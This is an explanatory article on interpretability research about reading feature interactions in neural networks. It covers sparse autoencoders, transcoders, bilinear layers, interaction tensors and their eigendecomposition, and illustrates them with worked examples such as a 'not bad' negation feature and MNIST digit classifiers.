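# Neural networks and sparse autoencoders built so that feature interactions can be read

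## What is a feature interaction, and why is it hard to read in an ordinary network?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its researchers have become fairly good at listing the properties, or features, that a network represents at a given moment, such as that the text is French, that a word is a surname, or that the sentence contains a negation. They have had less success in explaining how a network combines two features into a third. In a combination of this kind, called a feature interaction, the effect of one feature on the output depends on another. For example, "not bad" is mild praise although neither word is praise on its own, so a network that handles the phrase correctly has to compute something from the pair. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that the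 most popular tools describe which features are present but not how the network forms them.

### Activations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activations, and its layers revise that list one after another. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its classic form:

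MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the incoming list of activations. The matrix W₁ turns it into a longer list of hidden values, the neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, W₂ brings the result back to the original length, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many recent models use a gated variant with a third matrix. Without σ, the MLP would be linear. Changing two inputs together would always have the sum of their separate effects, so nothing could interact. The interactions therefore come from the nonlinearity, which also makes them hard to read.

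A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so most neurons can't be read as standing for one property. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighting of many numbers, that they take to stand for one property of the input. The assumption that properties correspond to directions works in many cases but fails in some, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation.

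Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. An encoder computes the latents from the activations, and a decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per latent, scaled by how active that latent is. For a model with 1,000 activations per token, the dictionary might hold 32,000 latents. One simple rule for limiting how many are active is TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used k = 32 in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and sometimes an unreliable one. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its latents reappear.

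### Links and pairwise interactions

Suppose an MLP has one SAE on its input activations and another on its output activations. Each output latent is then a function of the input latents. To compute it, we decode the input latents into activations, run the MLP, and encode the result. Two different questions about this function are easy to confuse.

A link is the dependence of one output latent on one input latent. Farnik and colleagues measure it with a first derivative, which is how fast the output latent changes when the input latent changes slightly and everything else is held fixed. A pairwise interaction is the part of an output that depends on two inputs jointly and cannot be split into a separate contribution from each. The mixed second derivative measures how fast the link from one input changes as the other input changes. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) traces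 this definition partly to Friedman and Popescu, who squared the derivative and averaged it over the data. *SmoothHess* does neither, so its measure keeps the sign and describes the interaction near one particular input example.

Now let n be the strength of a negation feature and s the strength of a sentiment feature, such as one for "bad". Let the output y = n·s be the strength of a feature for "not bad". If either input feature is absent, y is zero however strong the other is. The link from n to y is ∂y/∂n = s, and the link from s to y is ∂y/∂s = n. The interaction, ∂²y/∂n∂s, equals 1 at every input.

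Links and interactions can't be used in place of each other. When n and s are both zero, both links are zero but the interaction is still 1. By contrast, y = 2n + 3s has links of 2 and 3 everywhere and no interaction. An analyst can use a short list of links to see which inputs to look at, but not how those inputs combine.

Pearce and colleagues found a latent roughly like the one in this example in a small language model trained on simple stories. It activates strongly when negation and negative sentiment occur together, but hardly at all when only one is present.

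Methods that score inputs one at a time can miss interactions between them. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network that computes exclusive-or, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. A standard attribution method gave identical scores to the case with both inputs on and the case with both off, and only an interaction score distinguished the two. The paper also compares two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained transformer rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, relying mostly on negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

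### The same example in a ReLU network

An MLP of the classic form never multiplies one input by another. What it can compute is ReLU(n + s − 1), which *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) uses to build a logical AND out of a single neuron. When n and s are each 0 or 1, this agrees with n·s in all four cases. Elsewhere the two part company:

| n, s | n·s | Interaction in n·s | ReLU(n + s − 1) | Interaction in ReLU(n + s − 1) |
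|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The neuron is off below the line n + s = 1, so its output is flat there. Above the line, the output is n + s − 1, and each input contributes separately. The mixed second derivative is therefore zero on both sides. The inputs interact only at the line itself, where the slope jumps and the derivative doesn't exist.

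Yet the neuron computes an AND. The interaction appears when the inputs change by a large step instead of an infinitesimal one, since f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) equals 1 for both functions. If n and s each run only from 0.6 to 1, the same sum over the corners of this smaller square is 0.16 for the product (the area of the square) and 0 for the ReLU. The ReLU's result depends on whether the square crosses the line n + s = 1, where the neuron turns on. None of the neuron's parameters (weights of 1 and 1, and a constant of −1) is the strength of the interaction.

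Any network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and methods that rely on them find no interactions. The usual fix is to smooth the network. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a rounded version of it. Torop and colleagues blur the whole network's output with a Gaussian, which averages it over random nudges to the input. But the measured interaction then depends on the amount of blur. For ReLU(n + s − 1) at n = s = 1, a blur with standard deviation 0.1 gives an interaction of practically zero, and a blur of 0.5 gives about 0.21. On the line n + s = 1, where the ReLU bends, the same two blurs give 2.8 and 0.56.

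Torop and colleagues encountered this problem in a six-layer network that had memorised a surface with a different interaction in each quadrant (5, 3, 12 and −10). At the centre, their own estimate stays at the average, 2.5, except with very slight smoothing, when it becomes noisy. The SoftPlus estimate is 2.5 only within a narrow range of smoothing. Networks built with smooth activation functions avoid the zeros, but their interactions generally vary from input to input, so a single number still can't describe them.

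In a real network, an interaction rarely has a dedicated neuron. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes ReLU constructions that compute pairwise ANDs with shared neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features typically combine a large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. An analyst may have to follow all of them to trace how one input latent affects one output latent.

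### Estimating interactions after training

Because the weights are so hard to read, analysts mostly estimate interactions by running the network on data and seeing what depends on what. Ablation sets a latent to zero and measures the change in the output. Activation patching is similar, but replaces the latent's value with one from another input. Gradient attribution multiplies each latent's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that latent. This takes much less compute, because one backward pass gives that output's gradients for every latent.

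When n and s are both 1, the gradient method assigns each input a score of 1 for the product n·s, so the scores total 2 for an output of 1. Ablating either input removes the whole output, so single ablations double-count in the same way. Barez and colleagues note that scores from a first-order approximation may not fully capture interaction effects. Detecting the interaction by ablation requires removing pairs as well. A dictionary of 32,000 latents contains about 512 million pairs, though with TopK at k = 32 at most 496 of them are active on any one token.

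The estimated importance of a feature also depends on the choice of data. Suppose n and s are always 0 or 1. Over all inputs that contain a negation, the average effect of ablating n is the share that also contain the sentiment. If that share is one in ten in news articles and six in ten in film reviews, the estimated importance of n is 0.1 on the articles and 0.6 on the reviews, even though the network is the same. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example with surnames. Patching on one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames triggers some output feature. It doesn't show whether English surnames would trigger it too, or whether the Polish feature is active on some inputs where the output feature is not. Testing many inputs and averaging the results would cover more cases, but the average no longer shows what mattered on any one input.

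Methods that measure interactions directly also involve a free choice, the baseline input. The method of Janizek and colleagues, like the related one in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025), integrates the mixed second derivative along a path from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the change in each of the two variables. For the product n·s at (1, 1), a baseline of n = s = 0 gives a positive interaction score. A baseline of n = 1, s = 0 gives a score of zero because n doesn't change, and the whole change in output is attributed to s. Janizek and colleagues average over several baselines from the training set, which makes the score depend on the data again.

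A more ambitious answer is to train a transcoder, a wider MLP with sparsely active hidden units, called latents, to reproduce the original MLP's output from the same input. The training loss is the squared error between the two outputs plus a penalty on the activity of the latents. The direct influence of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is then the product of two factors: how active the earlier latent is on the current input, and a fixed number computed from the weights. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses transcoders because no such fixed connections run through the original MLP. Transcoders also seem to lose little interpretability compared with SAEs. In a blind rating, Dunefsky and colleagues found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents.

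This is an improvement over gradients, but the fixed number describes only one earlier latent at a time. Two earlier latents combine inside the later latent's ReLU, where the n + s − 1 problem returns. Pearce and colleagues add that a transcoder, like gradient attribution, depends on a dataset, so it may perform poorly on inputs unlike that data and may miss part of the MLP's nonlinear computation.

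Estimates of interactions are still useful. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much of the joint effect of several SAE latents remains unexplained after adding up their individual effects. Including pairwise terms improved the ranking of unseen combinations in all 18 settings. In a steering test on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the ranking score rose from 0.59 to 0.78. So interactions matter for what models do, but terms fitted to sampled combinations of latents do not show how the weights produce the effect.

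### Building readable interactions in

One alternative is to change the network. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed bilinear layers, which are MLPs that multiply two linear maps of the input and have no other nonlinearity. A fixed table of weights then gives every pairwise interaction, and n·s is a single coefficient in that table. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that no equivalent table exists for an MLP with a nonlinear activation function, the kind most deployed language models use.

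The other option is to leave the network alone and change how the SAEs are trained. Farnik and colleagues train a pair of SAEs, one before an MLP and one after it, and penalize the derivatives between their latents so that each output latent has strong links to only a few input latents. They compare this to a computer function that takes 5 arguments rather than 32,000, since a function with 32,000 would be nearly impossible to reason about. Their penalty leaves fewer strong links, whereas a bilinear layer makes the interactions explicit, so success with one method isn't evidence that the other works.

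Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretability work in general: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Four narrower criteria are more useful for judging whether feature interactions are readable.

- Exactness: do the stated terms reproduce the layer's output, or only approximate it? A coefficient of 1 on n·s is exact. A smoothed estimate for a ReLU neuron isn't.
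- Number of terms: a layer with 1,000 inputs has 500,500 distinct pairs for every output, counting each input paired with itself, so an exact table can still be far more than anyone will read.
- Human interpretability: can people tell what the latents in a term stand for, and why that combination should produce that output? Ratings of single latents, the usual evidence, cover only the easier half of this.
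- Validity on new inputs: do the terms still hold on text unlike the text used to find them? An interaction taken exactly from the weights holds for any activations that enter the layer. The labels on its inputs and outputs are another matter, since in deeper models they usually come from SAEs trained on some dataset, a limitation that Pearce and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

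## How does a bilinear layer state its interactions exactly?

A bilinear layer is a simplified version of something that most current language models already contain, an MLP built around a gated linear unit (GLU). Dauphin and colleagues introduced GLUs in 2017, for convolutional networks. An MLP of this kind multiplies its input by two matrices instead of one, passes one of the two results through a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the results together entry by entry:

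MLP(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

W and V each turn the input x into a list of hidden values, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and P maps the product back to the length of x. In the first GLUs, σ was the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each entry of σ(Vx) then acts as a gate on the matching entry of Wx, blocking it when the value is near 0 and letting it through when the value is near 1.

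In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried replacing the sigmoid with other functions. One variant, SwiGLU, uses Swish(t) = t · sigmoid(t). According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), it is now a standard part of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. The third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. Shazeer credits "divine benevolence" for the improvement and offers no explanation of why gating helps.

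Another of Shazeer's variants had no nonlinear function at all. Taking σ out leaves the bilinear layer:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Shazeer noted in 2020 that Dauphin and colleagues had already suggested the bilinear layer and had traced it to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton. In Shazeer's tests, the layer did nearly as well as SwiGLU.

A SwiGLU layer differs from a bilinear layer by one factor. If w and v are the rows of W and V that feed one hidden unit, the unit's value is (w·x)(v·x) in a bilinear layer and (w·x)(v·x) · sigmoid(v·x) in a SwiGLU layer. The sigmoid is about 0.12 when v·x is −2, 0.5 when v·x is 0, and about 0.88 when v·x is 2. Because it changes with the input, no fixed number gives the strength with which two inputs interact in a SwiGLU layer. Pearce and colleagues point out that a general form of Swish, t · sigmoid(βt), connects the two designs. At β = 0 the sigmoid equals 0.5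 everywhere, and the SwiGLU layer becomes a bilinear one with its output halved.

### Sharkey's proposal

Shazeer was interested in performance. In 2023, Lee Sharkey suggested in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that bilinear layers would be good for interpretability. Sharkey worried that a network might represent far more features than it has neurons, perhaps exponentially more, which would be too many for anyone to list. But an analyst who knew the rule by which a layer builds new features from old ones might not need the full list, just as someone who understands a program's code doesn't need a list of everything it could output.

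That rule is hard to find for an ordinary MLP. Sharkey treats the nonlinearity as a list of modifiers that multiply the linear result Wx. With ReLU, each modifier is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. But the analyst has to run the layer to find out which neurons are on, and so has to assume the computation that needed explaining. In a bilinear layer, the modifiers are the result of a second linear function, and analysts already know how to study linear functions.

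Sharkey uses this to distinguish between kinds of nonlinearity. In a bilinear layer, an input feature's contribution is a sum with one term for each pair of features, so Sharkey calls such layers "additively pairwise nonlinear". In a standard MLP, the contribution depends on all the other features at once and doesn't split into a sum. The note contains no experiments, but the algebra doesn't depend on any. It describes its discussion of how features are built as speculative.

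### From weights to a table of pairs

Take hidden unit a, with rows w and v as before. Multiplying out the brackets gives

h(a) = (w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Each term is the product of two inputs, xᵢ and xⱼ, and a fixed number, wᵢvⱼ. These numbers form the matrix w vᵀ, with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, and the unit's value is exactly h(a) = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x.

Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of hidden units, with weights from P. The tables therefore add up in the same proportions. Output k has the table

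B(k, i, j) = Σₐ P(k, a) W(a, i) V(a, j)

and its value is the sum of B(k, i, j) xᵢ xⱼ over all i and j. The tables for all the outputs, stacked, make a three-way array, the interaction tensor.

An analyst usually cares about a direction u in the output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular next word, rather than a single coordinate. The strength of the output along u is u·y = xᵀQx, where the table Q is the sum of the output tables, each weighted by the matching entry of u.

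Q still has one redundancy. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of the entries at (i, j) and (j, i) affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average keeps that sum, so ½(Q + Qᵀ) gives the same output as Q. Pearce and colleagues use this symmetric version throughout and call it the interaction matrix.

Symmetry also gives the table an advantage over the weights. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) applies a classical result called polarisation, by which every quadratic function has exactly one symmetric table. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function if and only if their symmetric tensors are equal. Their weights can differ even when the function is the same, because swapping W with V, reordering the hidden units, or doubling a row of W and halving the matching row of V doesn't change what a layer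 computes.

The interaction matrix also gives both quantities defined earlier for pairs of features. The mixed second derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ is 2Q(i, j) at every input. The link from xᵢ to the output is 2 Σⱼ Q(i, j) xⱼ, so row i of the matrix determines how the link varies with the input.

### The "not bad" example

Take the negation strength n and the sentiment strength s from the earlier example. One hidden unit is enough to compute n·s. Set w = (1, 0), so that w·x = n, and v = (0, 1), so that v·x = s, and give the unit an output weight of 1. The matrix w vᵀ has a 1 in the row for n and the column for s, and zeros elsewhere. Averaging it with its transpose gives the interaction matrix:

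| | n | s |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0 | ½ |
| s | ½ | 0 |

The output is ½·n·s + ½·s·n = n·s, which is zero when n = 0 and equals s when n = 1. The zeros on the diagonal mean that neither feature produces output alone. The interaction is the sum of the two off-diagonal entries, ½ + ½ = 1, which equals the mixed derivative of n·s.

A different layer gives the same table. It has two hidden units, ((n + s)/2)² and ((n − s)/2)², and subtracts the second from the first. The first unit's table has ¼ in every cell. The second has ¼ on the diagonal and −¼ off it. Subtracting leaves zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two cells. An analyst who inspected this layer neuron by neuron would find that one unit responds to the sum of the two features and the other to their difference, and might not think of negation.

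A single bilinear layer can represent interactions only between pairs of features. For example, when the inputs are 0 or 1, the ReLU neuron ReLU(n + s + t − 2) computes a three-way AND. No single bilinear layer can compute this function, because a quadratic has no n·s·t term. A network needs a second bilinear layer to do so, and interactions are harder to read across layers.

### Biases

Without constants, a bilinear layer has only terms that are products of pairs of inputs. Doubling the input therefore multiplies the output by four, as Logan Riggs notes in the discussion under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), and reversing the sign of the input leaves the output unchanged. So the layer can't compute even a simple function like 2n + 3s.

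Adding a constant to each branch, b to the first and c to the second, fixes this:

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc

Pearce and colleagues call the parts of this sum the interaction, linear and constant terms. In an ordinary layer, a bias only shifts a neuron's input by a fixed amount. Here, each bias also multiplies the opposite branch, so it sets how strongly single features act.

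The table format survives if the input gets one extra entry that always equals 1. With x′ = (x, 1), the enlarged matrices are

W′ = [W, b₁] and V′ = [V, b₂]

so that W′x′ = Wx + b₁ and V′x′ = Vx + b₂. Pearce and colleagues print b₂ in both matrices, and the slip is still there in the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Taken literally, that formula would give the wrong linear and constant terms whenever the two biases differ. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), gives each matrix its own bias, as do Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues.

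A linear effect then appears in the table as an interaction with the constant. For 2n + 3s, the symmetric table has 1 for n with the constant, 1.5 for s with the constant, and 0 for n with s. If n and s are each 0 or 1, their logical OR is n + s − n·s. Its table has ½ for each input with the constant and −½ for n with s.

Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no loss of performance. The exception was a toy classifier that had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a target digit, or to the target's photographic negative. This decision requires a threshold, and without biases the model used quadratic patterns that generalised badly. Pearce and colleagues also warn that including biases isn't always sufficient, since training often fails to use them.

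### The same table in SAE latents

So far the rows and columns of the table stand for individual activations. To get a table that people can read, the analyst rewrites it in terms of SAE latents. Suppose the input SAE rebuilds x as a sum of decoder directions d(b), each multiplied by the strength z(b) of its latent. On the output side, the encoder of the other SAE takes the product of y with a direction e(a) to decide how active latent a should be. Substituting both into the layer gives

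e(a)·y = Σ_b Σ_c b̃(a, b, c) z(b) z(c)

b̃(a, b, c) = Σₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ eₖ(a) B(k, i, j) dᵢ(b) dⱼ(c)

The index a always refers to the output latent, and b and c refer to the input latents. This corrects another slip in the formulas of Pearce and colleagues, who put the output latent first when they define the tensor and last when they use it. The left side is the output latent's value before the encoder applies ReLU or TopK.

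The output side uses the encoder's directions because the encoder determines whether a latent is active. The decoder's directions describe what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes a more general version with a dictionary of feature directions on all three sides. That version measures how far the output points along each feature, which equals a latent's value only if its encoder and decoder directions are the same.

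If a is a latent for "not bad", b is a latent for negation and c is a latent for negative sentiment, then b̃(a, b, c) is the number that was ½ in the small example. It depends only on the weights and the two dictionaries, so it is the same for every token, and only the strengths z(b) and z(c) vary. Unlike the fixed numbers in a transcoder, it applies to a pair of latents, b and c.

Most of the tensor is irrelevant on any one token. Pearce and colleagues use TopK with k = 30, so at most 30 input latents are active. Counting 435 pairs and 30 self-interactions, each output latent has at most 465 terms. If the input SAE adds a constant vector to its reconstruction, as many do, that vector acts as an extra latent that is always active and supplies linear terms, as a bias does.

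### What "exact" covers

The formula exactly relates the vector that enters W and V to the vector that leaves P. Analysts normally want to describe a longer stretch of the network, where the guarantee of exactness is weaker.

SAE reconstructions are imperfect, for a start. Let x̂ be the reconstruction of the input and ε the part that it misses, so that x = x̂ + ε. The true output along u is then

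xᵀQx = x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQε + εᵀQε

and the latent table contains only the first term. The middle term is the awkward one, because in it the missing part multiplies the latents that the SAE did find. A small error can therefore matter if it lies in a direction with which an active latent interacts strongly.

These errors aren't always small. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one MLP in a 335-million-parameter model and report a normalised squared error of 0.15 to 0.17, which means the missing part is about 0.4 times as long as the vector being reconstructed. An input SAE with errors that large would leave a good deal of the input out of the table. Errors in an output SAE's reconstruction don't affect the formula for a latent's value, because the encoder takes the real y as its input. But later layers also receive the part of y that no latent captures, and the table has no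 row for it.

The encoder then applies its nonlinearity. A ReLU is easy to account for, but TopK is harder because whether a latent stays on depends on the values of the other latents. With k = 30, a latent with a value of 3 stays on if the thirtieth-largest value on that token is 2, but is set to zero if it is 4. A change in an unrelated input feature can therefore raise other latents enough to switch off the "not bad" latent, even though the coefficients for "not bad" don't involve that feature.

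Normalisation causes a similar problem at the bilinear layer's input. Most transformers rescale the activations before an MLP, typically by dividing them by their root mean square. Pearce and colleagues trained their input SAEs on the activations between attention and the MLP, and in Llama-type models, which theirs follow, a normalisation layer comes after that point. Every product in the table is therefore divided by the mean square of all the activations. Suppose there are just three activations, n, s and an unrelated t, and the layer computes n·s. With n = s = 1 and t = 0, the mean square is 2/3 and the output is 1.5. Raising t to 2 raises the mean square to 2 and lowers the output to 0.5, even though the interaction matrix has only zeros for t.

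Without biases, this division scales all the interactions on a given token by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of them matter most. The factor differs between tokens, though, so interactions can't be compared reliably across them. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg report that in early experiments with image classifiers they could include normalisation layers in their analysis with similar results, but they left these layers out of the models they present. Riggs says that this kind of normalisation also fits the tensor framework, but leaves the explanation to forthcoming work.

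### The size of the table

Exactness has a more practical drawback. The small language model in which Pearce and colleagues found their negation latents has 33 million parameters, a width of 512 and a hidden width of 2,048. Each of its SAEs has four times as many latents as there are activations. A single MLP layer of that model gives the following numbers, with a Llama-3-8B layer for comparison:

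| | Calculation | Entries | Distinct entries after symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights W, V and P | 3 × 512 × 2,048 | 3.1 million | – |
| Interaction tensor, in activations | 512³ | 134 million | 67 million |
| Interaction tensor, in latents | 2,048³ | 8.6 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Interaction tensor at the width of Llama-3-8B, in activations | 4,096³ | 69 billion | 34 billion |

The last row is hypothetical, since Llama-3-8B uses SwiGLU. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* gives the figure of 69 billion for one layer, and notes that the model has 32 layers and would need training from scratch in bilinear form. The count grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so making both dictionaries four times larger multiplies it by 64. Reading the 4.3 billion distinct entries in the third row at one per second would take about 136 years.

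Storage is the smaller problem. At four bytes per number, the full latent tensor for one layer takes 34 gigabytes, but there is no need to build it. Any entry can come straight from the weights:

b̃(a, b, c) = Σₕ (e(a)·p(h)) (w(h)·d(b)) (v(h)·d(c))

where h runs over the 2,048 hidden units and p(h) is the column of P for unit h. (Averaging this with the same expression after swapping b and c gives the symmetric version.) The three factors come from three tables of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, about 12.6 million numbers in all. An analyst can compute those once and look up any of the 8.6 billion interactions when the need arises.

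Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the weights as a decomposition of the tensor into a sum of simple pieces, one for each hidden unit, where each piece is a product of three lists of numbers. All 8.6 billion entries in the table follow from 3.1 million weights and the two dictionaries. The entries therefore can't vary independently, and a much shorter description may be possible.

Sharkey's note suggests starting by reading only the largest coefficients, or by favouring pairs of features that often occur together, since a large coefficient has no effect if its two features are never active on the same token. Filtering by co-occurrence is sensible, but it makes the choice of what to read depend on a dataset again, even though the coefficients themselves don't. Sharkey also suggests decomposing the tensor mathematically, and Pearce and colleagues took up that idea by breaking each interaction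 matrix into its eigenvectors.

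## How is a large interaction table reduced to a few readable patterns?

In a bilinear layer that takes 512 activations, the interaction matrix for a single output has 131,328 distinct entries. Starting with the largest entries, as Sharkey suggested, helps only if a few stand out. There is little reason to expect that in the raw activations, because a feature usually spreads over many of them. Pearce and colleagues instead describe the same matrix in new coordinates, chosen so that no two coordinates interact.

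### Turning products into squares

The technique is eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of a matrix Q is a direction v that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. (These v's are not the rows of the weight matrix V.) A symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and all its eigenvalues are real numbers. The output along a direction u then becomes

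u·y = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each term takes the strength of the input along one eigenvector, squares it and multiplies it by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. There are no cross terms between different eigenvectors. Terms with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and terms with a negative one can only lower it.

For n·s, the interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two cells. Its eigenvalues are +½, for the direction (n + s)/√2, and −½, for the direction (n − s)/√2:

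n·s = ½((n + s)/√2)² − ½((n − s)/√2)²

| n, s | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0, 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A product therefore appears as a difference of two squares. This is the two-unit version of the "not bad" layer from the previous section. Eigendecomposition produces this version regardless of which one the network learned. The two terms make sense only as a pair, because an analyst who kept just the positive one would conclude that negation alone produces a quarter of the output.

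Rewriting the table as eigenvectors and eigenvalues is exact, but it doesn't make the table smaller, because the 512 eigenvectors and their eigenvalues hold as much information as the original. It helps when most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, because the matrix is then approximately low-rank and the analyst can drop most of the terms. For any given number of terms, keeping the eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the smallest total squared error in the table's entries. It may not give the smallest error on real data, because a term with a large eigenvalue hardly matters if real inputs seldom point along its eigenvector.

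### Strokes and edges

Pearce and colleagues tried this on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with 70,000 small grayscale images. Their network turns the 784 pixels of an image into 512 activations, passes them through one bilinear layer and computes a score for each of the ten classes. Each class has its own output direction, and therefore its own interaction matrix with 512 eigenvectors. Because the step from pixels to activations is linear, they could draw every eigenvector as an image, with positive pixels in blue and negative pixels in red.

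Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The top positive eigenvector for a digit usually showed either a stroke specific to that digit or something like a typical example of it. For the digit 5, the first two detected the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to read. Many showed a stroke that would turn the digit into a different one, such as a 4 into a 9.

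On clothing, the top eigenvectors look like edge detectors, for example at the gap between trouser legs. An image that covers only the blue region or only the red region gets a strong response, because squaring removes the difference in sign. An image that covers both gets little response, because the two regions cancel before squaring. The response is therefore strong when one side of a boundary is bright and the other is dark, regardless of which side is bright.

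The terms can also explain individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 got about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, but the network classified it correctly because the negative terms lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8. In another case, the network misclassified a 2 as a 7 because its flat top and steep diagonal matched the main pattern for 7 better than the curvier patterns for 2.

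Pearce and colleagues found similar patterns across training runs when they trained networks of six widths, from 30 to 1,000, and averaged over five runs of each. Between runs of the same width, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Two random directions among 784 pixels would typically score about 0.04, though that is a lenient comparison because any two patterns fitted to centred digits will have something in common. Networks of different widths were less alike. In their workshop paper, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg compared widths 30 and 300 and found similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6 for the best-matching top eigenvectors, although some pairs at that level still looked alike. A layer may not need to be exactly bilinear to produce these patterns. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*,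 Abohwo and Mosen (2025) used a layer with a specially designed gate, and its top eigenvectors were about 0.95 similar to a bilinear layer's.

Dropping most of the eigenvectors reduces accuracy very little. Pearce and colleagues put the loss at 0.01% when they keep only a handful per digit. That would be one image in the 10,000-image test set, and the axis of their chart has no label below 0.1%, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A safer figure comes from the workshop paper, where keeping 10 of 300 eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Either way, an analyst can look at about a hundred pictures for the whole classifier instead of several thousand.

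### When there is no output direction to start from

In a classifier, the classes supply the output directions. A layer in the middle of a network has no such obvious list, and for this case Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD). They flatten the interaction matrix for each output into one long row and stack the rows. For ten digits and 512 activations, this gives a table with 10 rows and 262,144 columns. An ordinary SVD then splits it into a sum:

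B = σ₁ u₁ ⊗ q₁ + σ₂ u₂ ⊗ q₂ + …

Each u is a direction in the output, and each q becomes an interaction matrix when reshaped into a square. ⊗ means that every entry of u multiplies every entry of q, and σ gives the size of the whole term. The analyst can find the eigenvectors of each reshaped q as before. If one output computes n·s and another computes 2n·s, analyzing each class separately gives the same product twice, while the SVD gives it once, with an output direction that covers both.

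On the digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Later directions were harder to describe, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the results were not much more interpretable than analyzing each digit separately. They expect the method to be more useful, but also to require more computation, when there are many more outputs.

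An SVD also ranks dimensions using only the layer's own weights. This can be misleading in a deeper network, where a dimension that looks important in one layer can have little effect on the final answer. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a network with three bilinear layers, each 256 wide, on photographs of house numbers. This is a harder test than MNIST, and a linear model got only 23% right, while theirs got about 85%. When they applied an SVD to each layer separately, the layers seemed to need between 83 and 229 dimensions. When they measured each dimension by its effect on the whole network, the figures fell to between 2 and 13.

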